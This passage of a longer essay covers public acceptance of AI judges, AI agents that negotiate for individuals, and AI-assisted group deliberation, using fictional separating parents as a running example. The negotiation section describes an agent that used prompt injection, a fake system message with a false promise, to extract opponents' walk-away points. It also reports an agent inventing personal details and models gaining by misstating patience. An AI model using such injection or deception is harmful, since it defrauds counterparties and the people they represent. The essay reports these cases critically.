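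In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, giving a human the final say closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Langenbach's earlier abstract reports that the gap between human and robot courts was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Both results could be explained if some Black participants expect less fairness from a human judge, since they may then be less bothered when an algorithm replaces the judge and less reassured when a judge signs its recommendation. Neither abstract reports a test of this explanation, but a traffic policing experiment that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe is consistent with it. Black participants in that experiment preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the town's police were Black.

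### Human-washing

The 2026 paper warns that its main result could help institutions mislead people through human-washing, which means using nominal human review to make a machine's decision look legitimate. Suppose a court buys software that consistently undervalues unpaid childcare when it divides a couple's property. If the software issued rulings by itself, many people would distrust them and some would demand an investigation. So the court has a judge glance at each ruling and sign it. The public then rates the procedure as highly as an ordinary court, and the pressure to investigate falls even though the rulings haven't changed.

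This could happen without a court intending it. Thorough review takes hours of a judge's time, and in these experiments the gap closed without it. An administrator who has to cut costs and looks only at public approval will conclude that brief review is good enough. Nevada's plan for five-minute rulings on unemployment benefits would probably do well in a survey of this kind.

It is harder to say whether the participants were mistaken. Some may have wanted a person who answers for the decision, and a judge who signs a ruling does answer for it, at least formally. Others may have assumed that the judge would catch a bad recommendation, which is unlikely if the judge barely reads it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found some evidence of more than one motive. Beliefs about accuracy helped explain why participants liked closely involved officials, but did not explain why participants disliked the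 machine on its own.

Participants also had little reason to think hard about what a judge can find out in a few minutes, since they only had to read a description and give a rating. If Sam lost his weekday nights with the children and then learned that the judge had skimmed the file, he would probably be much angrier than a participant who read about a brief review in a survey.

### Which disputes and which roles

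Experiments on AI judges cover only part of the range from private advice to binding rulings. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, reviews the wider evidence and finds many studies in which people prefer a human and some in which they prefer an algorithm. People tend to value AI for accuracy, consistency and impartiality, and humans for empathy and discretion. They can also see an advantage in AI and still want a human judge. In a study by Benjamin Chen and Zhiyu Li that the review cites, 87.7 percent of respondents, including people who preferred a human, thought machine learning would make legal outcomes more determinate.

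People's acceptance of an AI adjudicator also depends on what the dispute is about. In *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable an AI adjudicator would be in 46 disputes, and ran a second study with 596 people. The disputes fell into two groups. People strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI for disputes about institutions and procedures, but still preferred a human in most of these.

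This may explain why the first experiments on John Smith found no difference between the camera case and the prison sentence case. All his opponents were companies or the state, so participants never had to imagine an algorithm deciding between two former partners. For Ruth and Sam's childcare, the gap might well be larger than the half point in the bail story. It might be smaller for their mortgage, since Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that views of AI in divorce cases depend on whether the question is about money or psychological matters.

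People's acceptance of AI may also depend on who controls the outcome. Ruth might tolerate an AI mediator that she would not trust as an arbitrator, because she could still reject a settlement. Sela (2018), in *Can computers be fair?*, compared online mediation and arbitration, each run by either software or a person, and measured how fair the disputants found the process. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite her work as part of the evidence that control over the outcome affects acceptance.

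Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that people viewed AI more favourably than a human in the early stages of a legal process and less favourably in the later ones. *Using AI in My Disputes?*, Choi's study of mediation, found a similar pattern through 12 interviews and a survey of 152 potential clients. The potential clients were more willing to let a mediator use AI to prepare than to use it during a session. Their acceptance also depended on whether they trusted the mediator to use AI responsibly. That is sensible if the mediator deserves the trust, but a mediator's good reputation can also lead clients to accept a bad tool.

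All these comparisons leave out the price. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues had 488 Germans read about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Each consults an AI, they fail to agree, and they go to court, where another AI handles the dispute without a human judge. The researchers call this mediation, but their definition covers everything from a proposal the parties can ignore to a binding decision, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people would accept one and reject the other.

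When asked whether the benefits of such AI mediation outweigh the risks, participants gave an average answer of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for private legal advice from an AI was 3.29. Participants worried most often about errors, followed by the lack of a human element. One wrote that "Human communication and activity will always beat AI." As benefits, they mentioned saving time and money far more often than better decisions, and a few expected to feel relieved at not having to face a human judge. People who distrusted the German legal system did not view the AI more favorably than people who trusted it.

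A person could rate an AI as less fair than a judge and still prefer it because it costs less and decides sooner. Participants in most fairness experiments don't have to choose between a fairer procedure and a cheaper, faster one.

### When people go through the procedure

People's opinions of an unfamiliar procedure may change once they have tried it. Park (2026), in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, ran an experiment with 1,000 people in South Korea on court-annexed mediation, which a court offers to the parties in a lawsuit. The AI could act as a chatbot mediator or draft the settlement proposal. Participants began with strong doubts about AI mediation, but these fell markedly after they went through the process and read the proposal. They also judged AI-drafted proposals significantly fairer and more accurate than human-drafted ones.

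People liked the AI's drafts better. But according to the abstract of *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), an earlier presentation of the study, neither the drafts nor the chatbot significantly affected willingness to accept the plan or satisfaction with the mediation. Park later reported that perceptions of fairness and accuracy fully accounted for acceptance and satisfaction. The two reports are compatible if the AI's authorship affected acceptance only through those perceptions and the total effect was too small to detect.

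Explaining the general rules raised acceptance only when a chatbot mediated. Explanations tailored to the case backfired when a human had written the proposal.

Because this was a web experiment, the fall in scepticism may not carry over to people whose own homes are at stake. The kind of experience people have with AI also seems to matter. In the German survey, people who used generative AI more often were not significantly more willing to accept AI mediation. Sam probably learns little about AI mediation from asking a chatbot for recipes.

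People judge human and AI procedures differently partly because of how they are labeled. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), people in a conflict wrote a story together with help from either a human or an automated mediator. They rated the two as equivalent in effectiveness, efficiency and fairness, although their overall impressions of the mediators differed. Their guesses about whether the mediator was a human or a computer had no significant relation to the truth, so they were judging it by how it behaved.

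An experiment by Eike Schneiders and colleagues, which Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe, more directly separated people's response to legal advice from their response to its source. People were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source, but they relied more on the lawyer when they did.

An AI mediator may get better ratings if it doesn't disclose that it is an AI, which could tempt companies that sell AI mediation to hide it. But the parties cannot consent to an AI mediator if they think they are talking to a person. Like human-washing, hiding the AI makes people more willing to accept a procedure by keeping them from knowing how it works.

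### From low ratings to refusal

The experiments give less support than they seem to for the argument that an AI should refuse to run a procedure if people find it less fair when an AI runs it. On this argument, a procedure is less legitimate when people find it less fair.

The gap is modest. In the larger study of John Smith's bail, the average rating without a hearing was 4.59 for a judge and 4.08 for an algorithm, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. People were lukewarm about the algorithm and only slightly more positive about the judge. Who made the decision and whether there was a hearing together explained about 3 percent of the differences between participants' ratings. Since nobody had to pay, move out or go to jail, we do not know whether a rating half a point lower would make people less likely to comply. Experiments that put people through a dispute and count the settlements, as *AI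 Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* does, come closer to answering that.

The results for hybrid procedures weaken the argument more. If low ratings were enough to show that an AI should refuse a role, high ratings should be enough to show that it may accept one. An AI could then decide any case as long as a judge glanced at the result and signed it, and hardly anyone who wants to keep AI out of judging would agree to that. If ratings do not fall when the judge's review becomes a formality, they cannot show whether the review works, and they are a poor guide to what an AI may do without it.

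The surveys measure perceived legitimacy. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, for example, asked participants, "How legitimate do you believe the judge's decision-making process was?" Whether an AI should refuse a role also depends on normative legitimacy, which the answers don't measure.

Courts can still use ratings to anticipate possible resistance to a new procedure and to see which groups human review fails to reassure. But the ratings are averages over people who had no stake in the case. If Ruth says before the mediation starts that she will not accept an AI in the room, her refusal is a far better reason for the AI to hand over to a human mediator than the opinions of 5,086 strangers about John Smith's bail. If she and Sam both understand what they are getting and still want the AI, the strangers' doubts are a weak reason for it to refuse.

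## Bargaining on one party's behalf

Most of the arguments for requiring a human hardly apply to an AI that bargains for Ruth. This role raises more practical questions about whether the agent gets Ruth a deal she wants and how it treats Sam.

Large companies faced these questions first. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Private individuals can now have an agent too. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI extended its Dots, personal agents that can make purchases, to a cheaper subscription. Dots and Meta's competing agent, Muse, can also access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). That access gives an assistant almost everything it needs to haggle with Sam.

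### From Ruth's wishes to a binding deal

Suppose Ruth has her agent bargain over the money from the house. The agent first has to find out what she wants and her walk-away point, the worst deal she would still prefer to no deal. Say that is 55 percent of what remains after the mortgage. Sam would accept as little as 40 percent, though neither Ruth nor her agent knows this. Any split that gives Ruth between 55 and 60 percent would suit them both better than no deal. If £300,000 remains, they are in effect bargaining over the £15,000 in that range.

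The agent then makes offers and concedes. It might open at 70 percent and lower its demand in steps while it watches how fast Sam's offers rise. Eventually it accepts an offer or ends the negotiation without a deal. Its acceptance commits Ruth if she has authorised it to accept.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried the whole sequence on its own staff in December 2025. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell, what they would like to buy and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel, without ever going back to the employees for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the actual goods. In a survey, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. (These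 were volunteers from an AI company, so the figure is probably higher than it would be elsewhere.)

The interviews took less than ten minutes, which caused some mistakes. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste remarkably well, as Anthropic noted, but a person would probably have remembered that he had one. Ruth's late shift on Wednesdays is another fact that a short interview could miss. A longer interview would catch some of these omissions, but not all, because people often work out what they want only when they see an offer.

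### Style and secrecy

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) tested bargaining styles on a much larger scale. They ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. Some negotiations were only about the price of a piece of furniture, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Others were about a rental or employment contract with several issues, where both sides can gain by conceding on the issues that matter less to them. A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness about one's own needs).

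Warm agents earned more on average because they reached more deals, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their talks broke down more often. MIT Sloan describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions called for ruthless tactics and no concern for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above everything else, then use what it had learned to get as much value as it could. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

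The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones. The agents also faced only other AIs, and Sam might find a machine's friendliness grating. But the trade-off between getting a deal and getting good terms is plausible, and it means the right style depends on what happens if the talks fail. Ruth would end up in court, so she should probably want a warm agent. A company with forty other suppliers can use a tougher one. An aggressive agent can also do well despite frequent rejections. In a multiplayer game described in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents that calculated their offers from probabilities earned the most, even though they made aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

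A delegate has to keep the walk-away point secret, whatever its style. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value in the competition, got the secret out of its opponents by prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that another AI will read. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the opponent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one. The message included a false promise that the sender would not see the answer. If Sam's agent did this to Ruth's, it would learn that she would take 55 percent, and the whole £15,000 would go to Sam. Ruth herself would probably not be fooled. The opposing agents rated Inject+Voss among the worst counterparts in the competition, but only after it had made its deals.

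### Knowing when to accept

It is hard to say whether an agent accepted a good deal without knowing what a good deal would have been. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, solved this by choosing a bargaining problem to which economists have worked out the answer. A manufacturer sells to a shop, and they bargain over the number of units *q* and the total payment *T*. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two sides take turns to make offers for up to ten rounds, and delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. Their profits before any delay are:

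- Seller: *T* − 30*q*
- Buyer: 60 × (expected sales) − *T*

Expected sales are lower than *q* because some units may go unsold. If demand is high and the shop orders 80 units, it can expect to sell about 76, for roughly $4,560. The seller's costs are $2,400, so any payment between those two figures leaves both sides with a profit. A buyer that multiplies 80 by the $60 price and gets $4,800 might agree to pay $4,700 and lose money.

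Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own, given beliefs it updates with each offer. Bargainers following this equilibrium would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. When each model bargained against itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and secured 95.4 percent of the possible joint profit before accounting for delay, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds. Delay reduced that profit by 21 to 34 percent, depending on how impatient the two sides were.

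Every agent had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money, but the weakest models agreed to such deals in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Two older models that do not reason before answering made nearly all of these mistakes, and in most cases a buyer had overestimated its revenue. Arithmetic errors are therefore no longer a good reason to keep leading models out of this job. A firm that uses a cheap model for thousands of small contracts still needs a program to check the profit before each deal goes through, as Liang and Xu recommend. Ruth can use a similar check for the mortgage, but not for her Wednesday nights, because nobody can write a formula for what they are worth to her.

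The agents also gave away much of the advantage of a strong position. Against a much more patient seller, an impatient buyer should get about 13 percent of the profit, but the agents' buyers got 40 percent. With the positions reversed, buyers should have got 91 percent but got 71 percent. Sam, who needs his money soon to rent a flat, would benefit from facing such an agent, but Ruth might think she was getting less than she was paying for.

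### Adviser, coach or delegate

Ruth could also make the decisions herself and use the AI only for help. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three roles for the same model. An adviser suggests a move, which the user can accept or change. A coach comments on a move the user has already drafted. A delegate makes the move itself, and the user can't veto it.

The researchers put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players couldn't see one another's values. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would each privately accept or decline. Everyone played three games, one with each kind of AI help, and could decide at every turn whether to use it. Afterwards, 44 percent said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19 percent the delegate and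 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI. One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control."

The delegate seemed to help participants most. Groups without AI had achieved 54 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to a delegate was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers compared three kinds of help with the same baseline, which made a chance finding more likely, and after the standard correction for multiple comparisons the delegate's gain was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). The baseline also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

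Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter." Accepted trades that began with the adviser's help created more joint value than those people devised alone (3.20 against 2.68), but people asked for that help only about half the time. They edited 29 percent of the suggested offers, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Coaching had even less effect, since players kept their original decision to accept or decline an offer 96 percent of the time. Time pressure on people with an adviser or coach may explain some of this, because they had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the model took more than 10 of them.

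The filter may also have benefits that the scores don't measure. People like even swaps, which earn them fewer chips but may show the other players that they can be trusted. That trust is worth nothing in a nine-turn game among strangers, but Ruth and Sam will be arranging school runs for another ten years, so Ruth might reasonably turn down her agent's cleverest offer because of how it would sound to Sam.

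In games with delegates, players who bargained by hand earned 21.6 percent more than people in the baseline groups. The delegates may have introduced better trades from which everyone gained, or the players who declined to delegate may have been good at the game. This result is also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, it gives some reassurance that a delegate doesn't have to exploit people, at least where there is plenty to gain by trading.

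### When one side has the better agent

Ruth's agent may be better than Sam's. Anthropic tested the effect of such a difference, without telling its employees, by running the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. The 186 deals that employees carried out came from one of the runs in which everyone had Opus.

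Anthropic estimated from the sales in all four runs that sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and that buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The 186 real deals averaged about $21.50, and the average over all four runs was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either side. Everyone in the real market had Opus, so nobody there lost that money. In the mixed runs, the difference was sometimes much larger. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Part of the price gap may come from Opus finding better trading partners rather than haggling better, though a seller would benefit either way.

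The disadvantaged side did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both parties, employees gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to rule out that many of them did see a difference. But the employees could compare the results of all four runs. In an ordinary market, Sam would see only the price he got, so he would have even less information to judge by.

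Someone with a weak agent probably could not make up for the disadvantage by telling it to be tough. One employee instructed his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and others gave similar instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than other buyers.

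Buying the most advanced model does not guarantee a good result either. Liang and Xu found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took a larger share than the smaller GPT-5-mini, as Project Deal would suggest. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the profit when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies. It was about as good as they were at finding profitable contracts, but it conceded too much when selling. These figures will change with every new model, and Sam would have to test an agent in the role he needs it for to find out whether it is any good.

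An AI has little reason to refuse to bargain for Ruth just because Sam's agent is worse. Human lawyers also differ in skill, and nobody expects the better one to withdraw. But a weaker agent can tell the person it represents about its limits. Sam's agent could tell him, for instance, that the same company sells a model that usually gets better prices. The company would benefit from selling him the better model, and the disclosure is also in Sam's interest.

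### When the other side knows it is a machine

In *Choose Your Agent*, players could not see who was using AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied what happens when players think they can. Its 2,234 participants, in 776 groups, split 12 points among three players ten times. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value until two agreed. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was human and nobody knew their own label, so the experiment measured only how people react to the label.

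In groups that contained both labels, players presented as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by players presented as human. Other players left those presented as AI out of slightly more deals, but most of the difference came from their smaller share of the deals that included them. Players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering the human 3.3 points and the supposed AI 2.4. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, even as players gained experience of playing together.

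Half of the groups read that the AI players were independent agents. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, so a person would bear the loss. People arguably should have been kinder in the second case, and the researchers predicted that they would be. The gap was £0.160 for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The data do not quite rule out a small benefit, but if Ruth's agent introduces itself as an AI acting for Ruth, naming her may not protect her much. However, these players knew nothing about the person behind the delegate. Sam knows Ruth, and in the middle of a separation that could make him either kinder or harsher.

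This makes disclosure expensive for the person who delegates. *Choose Your Agent* estimated that access to a delegate raised an individual's earnings by 16 percent, though this result was not statistically significant either, and the other players did not know about the delegate. The games are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but a penalty as large as the one Godazgar and colleagues measured could wipe out a gain of that size.

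### Rules for a delegate

Anthropic let its agents close deals without approval, but added in a footnote that this did not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. The principal could instead approve all final terms. That works for Ruth, who has one house to divide and can spend an evening reading the agreement. It works less well for a shop with four hundred suppliers, whose manager would soon be approving contracts without reading them carefully. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent's deal waits in a queue and takes effect unless the principal vetoes it in time. This seems sensible for small purchases that the buyer can return. For a home or the care of children, silence should not count as consent, since Ruth may not have looked at her phone. OpenAI's Dots already request approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026),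 in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. An agreement about where the children sleep should count as sensitive even though no money changes hands. It is harder to decide when an agent should consult its principal during the talks, and the answer depends on the alternatives to carrying on.

Sam also has a claim to know that he is bargaining with an AI. Otherwise he may take a warm message as a sign that Ruth is softening, when the AI writes that way only because it closes deals. But disclosure costs users money, and it costs most to people who need a delegate because they bargain badly or find it too painful to deal with the other side. If disclosure were voluntary, only honest users would bear that loss. A rule that binds everyone is fairer, and the loss may shrink as delegates become common. In groups where all three players were labelled as AI, average earnings were £0.768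 a round, not far below the £0.805 in all-human groups.

People disagree more about what a delegate may say, because they expect some bluffing in a negotiation. Ruth's agent can decline to reveal that she would take 55 percent, and it can open at 70, without lying. It would be lying if it invented a rival buyer for the house. It should also be truthful about its authority. If it falsely claims that it can commit Ruth, Sam may give notice on his flat because of a deal that doesn't exist. Pretending that it has to check with her is a familiar trick to win time and concessions.

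Agents can break such a rule without anyone telling them to. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The story did no harm, but an agent that invents details to be sociable might also invent a survey report on Ruth's roof.

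Honesty can also lead to a worse deal. In some negotiations, Liang and Xu varied how patient one side was said to be, and both agents took the stated figure as true. When waiting was moderately costly for the seller, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the figure overstated the seller's patience. Ruth's agent might also do better by claiming that she is happy to wait two years. An agent's lies can do more harm than a person's, which weakens the argument that Ruth's agent should be free to say whatever she might be tempted to say herself. A company's agent can repeat a lie to thousands of suppliers in an afternoon, and once everyone's agent lies about patience, nobody can believe a true statement about it either. The case for forbidding false statements is stronger than the case for making the agent reveal everything it knows.

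Finally, a delegate should not secretly serve both sides. Two copies of the same model can bargain against each other, as they did in Project Deal, if each has its own instructions and neither can read the other's. (The result can still be uneven. When Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer got 91 percent of the profit.) But if one agent knows that Ruth would take 55 percent and that Sam would let her have 60, it could settle anywhere in between, and neither of them could tell from the result whom it had favoured. A company that supplies agents to both could do the same by passing information between the agents. Ruth and Sam can openly ask one AI to hear them both in confidence, but it would then be acting as a mediator.

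## Helping a group find common ground

A facilitator often has to help a group write a statement that all its members can endorse. Suppose Ruth belongs to a committee of five parents that has to advise the council on traffic outside the school. Someone must combine the five opinions into one statement, and whoever writes it can easily favour their own view.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether an AI could write such statements. They built their system at Google DeepMind and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement by giving each other reasons.

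### From five opinions to one statement

The procedure takes about fifteen minutes per question:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, typically about 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the sixteen, based on what that member wrote.
4. The software treats the predictions as ballots and runs a simulated election, which one candidate wins.
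5. The software repeats this to get several winners. The members rank these themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The model writes new candidates that take the critiques into account, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others head to head wins. If none does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on how strong the victories are. The researchers wanted a rule under which copies of the same statement do not split the vote, because one model writes all the candidates and many will be similar.

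The members never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues compare the system to a mediator who meets each party alone and then makes a proposal. The system does not check facts, so if all five parents wrongly believe that a car hit a child last year, the statement may well repeat the error.

### What happened in the experiments

The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

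To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The AI's advantage was modest, and a professional facilitator might have done better than these amateurs. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

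In three rounds of data collection, members preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had access to the critiques. People ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher.

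The researchers also measured agreement within each group before and after. Their index is the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The index rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching to the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

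A comparison group of 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their index did not change. This suggests that a good shared statement brings people together more than reading separate opinions does. The comparison group did not hold a conversation, so the result doesn't show whether the machine works better than one. The convergence may not depend on AI, since in an exploratory analysis groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement had won.

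The researchers estimated how much the majority's and minority's opinions had contributed to each statement. They did this by converting each opinion and statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and placing it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise. But members' own views tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

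### What the team regards as unsolved

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, January 2026) describes the remaining obstacles to using the experimental systems in practice. One is that the model that predicts people's rankings, and so effectively votes for them in the simulated election, may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. If the model misreads a parent's opinion, it casts an inaccurate vote for them without their knowledge. The team suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

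The system also relies on people writing what they really think. Ruth might accept a short closure of the street but write that she would never accept any, hoping to pull the statement towards her view. Nobody has a good theory of how such a system responds to exaggeration, so it is hard to say whether this would work. People who use it repeatedly may find out by trial and error. They also have more reason to exaggerate when the council will act on the result, which was not the case for the participants in 2023.

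A model can read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody can easily check whether the resulting statement relies on an opinion that no one expressed. The statement might also be so bland that everyone can agree to it. The team proposes merging statements in layers. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would merge these statements ten at a time, then merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the text at every level.

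Layers make the process easier to check, but they can distort the result. Suppose every level follows its majority. A view then wins with the support of six of the ten clusters, six tables in each of those clusters and six people at each of those tables. In the worst case, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed residents would outvote the other 784. This makes it more important to choose a voting rule that does not just follow the majority, and the team points out that the rule in the Habermas Machine can be changed.

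### Two parents who lose every vote

Ruth's committee is considering three statements. In Statement A, the committee would ask the council to close the street to cars all day; in B, to close it for half an hour at the start and end of school; and in C, to leave it open. Ruth likes C best because she has to drive to work straight from the school gate, and one other parent also prefers it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
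|---|---|---|---|
| Three parents | A | B | C |
| Ruth and one other parent | C | B | A |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two. The Schulze method therefore picks A, although two of the five parents rank it last and none ranks B last.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a rule for finding common ground should not allow this. As they acknowledge, minorities did influence the statements in the 2024 experiments, but only on average, and they want a guarantee for every group. They take it from an idea the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981, the proportional veto core. Under this idea, a coalition of members can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. The smaller the coalition, the larger that share has to be:

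share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − (coalition's share of the members)

The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. On Ruth's committee:

- **A:** Ruth and her ally are two-fifths of the members, so they need to prefer more than three-fifths of the statements. They prefer both B and C, which is two-thirds, so they can block A.
- **C:** The other three parents need to prefer more than two-fifths. They prefer A and B, again two-thirds, so they can block C.
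- **B:** The three parents prefer only A to it, and one-third is less than the two-fifths they need. Ruth and her ally prefer only C, which is less than the three-fifths they need. All five together prefer nothing to B, so nobody can block it.

Only B is left. In practice, a group can reach this result by having members take turns striking out the statement they like least. Suppose the model has written sixteen candidates, five of them versions of A, six of B and five of C, and each parent strikes out three. The three parents use their nine strikes on all five versions of C and four of B. Ruth and her ally use their six on all five versions of A and one of B, which leaves one version of B.

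This depends on what the model wrote. If ten of the sixteen candidates had been versions of A, with three each of B and C, the same procedure would have left a version of A. Chooi and colleagues are open about this. The mix of candidates determines how much influence each coalition has, so they say that it has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. (They also show that ignoring the mix has its own cost. If a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone finds interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the Schulze method picks the insult as soon as a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto rule, any coalition of more than 1 percent of the members could block it.)

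The difference may be small in ordinary cases. Chooi and colleagues had a language model simulate 100 voters with varied backgrounds and rank 100 statements on each of six topics. They scored each chosen statement by how much the blocking rule had to be relaxed before nobody could block it, so zero is ideal. On abortion, the veto method averaged 0.0008 and the Schulze method 0.0108, while a statement picked at random scored 0.0609. Real people may be more stubborn than simulated voters. But on these figures, the main reason to change the rule is to protect groups like Ruth's, where the majority rule fails badly.

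The three parents could also object that they are the majority. Outvoting Ruth is normal if the committee has to make a decision, but she has a stronger claim to keep the option she likes least out of a text that begins "We, the parents". So the right rule depends on what the group will use the text for, which is a reason to let the group choose the rule.

### Whether deliberation should aim at agreement

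Some philosophers object to the goal of consensus itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine rests on a misreading of Habermas. For Habermas, people who deliberate have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. But they do not have to reach it, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". If five parents talk for an evening and discover that they want incompatible things, they have learned something true. According to Palomo Hernández, that result cannot count as a success for the machine, which fails if it does not produce an agreement.

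The developers reply, fairly convincingly, that a group statement does not have to express a single view, and that members may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues suggested that the group could state that it agrees on X but disagrees on Y. The council might find it more useful to read that all five parents think the crossing is dangerous but disagree about closing the street than to read a compromise nobody really wants. But the machine produces such a statement only if the model happens to write one and the members rank it highly. At the last step, members choose between two statements and cannot answer that neither represents them. Adding that option would be easy and would meet much of the objection.

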